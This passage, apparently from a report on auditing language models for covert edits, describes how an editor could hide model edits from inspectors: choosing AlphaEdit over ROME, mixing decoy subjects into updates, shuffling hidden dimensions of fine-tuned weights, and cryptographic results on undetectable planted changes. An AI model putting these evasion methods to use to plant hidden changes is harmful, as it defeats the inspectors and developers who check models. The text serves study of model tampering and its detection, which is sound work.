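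An editor who expects inspection can make it even harder. The simplest precaution is to use AlphaEdit instead of ROME, because that would defeat the method that reads out false answers. Sun, Luo and colleagues developed a way to mix decoy subjects into an update, so that their own recovery method identifies the wrong subjects while the edit still works. They intended this to protect private information that a developer had edited out, but a saboteur could use it too. For fine-tuned models, Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an editor could shuffle the order of the hidden dimensions, so that subtracting the original weights compares unrelated numbers. An inspector could notice the shuffle because the difference would be so large, but would have to undo it before learning anything about the edit.

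Cryptographic theory shows that, for some kinds of network, an editor could in principle plant certain changes that are computationally infeasible to detect.
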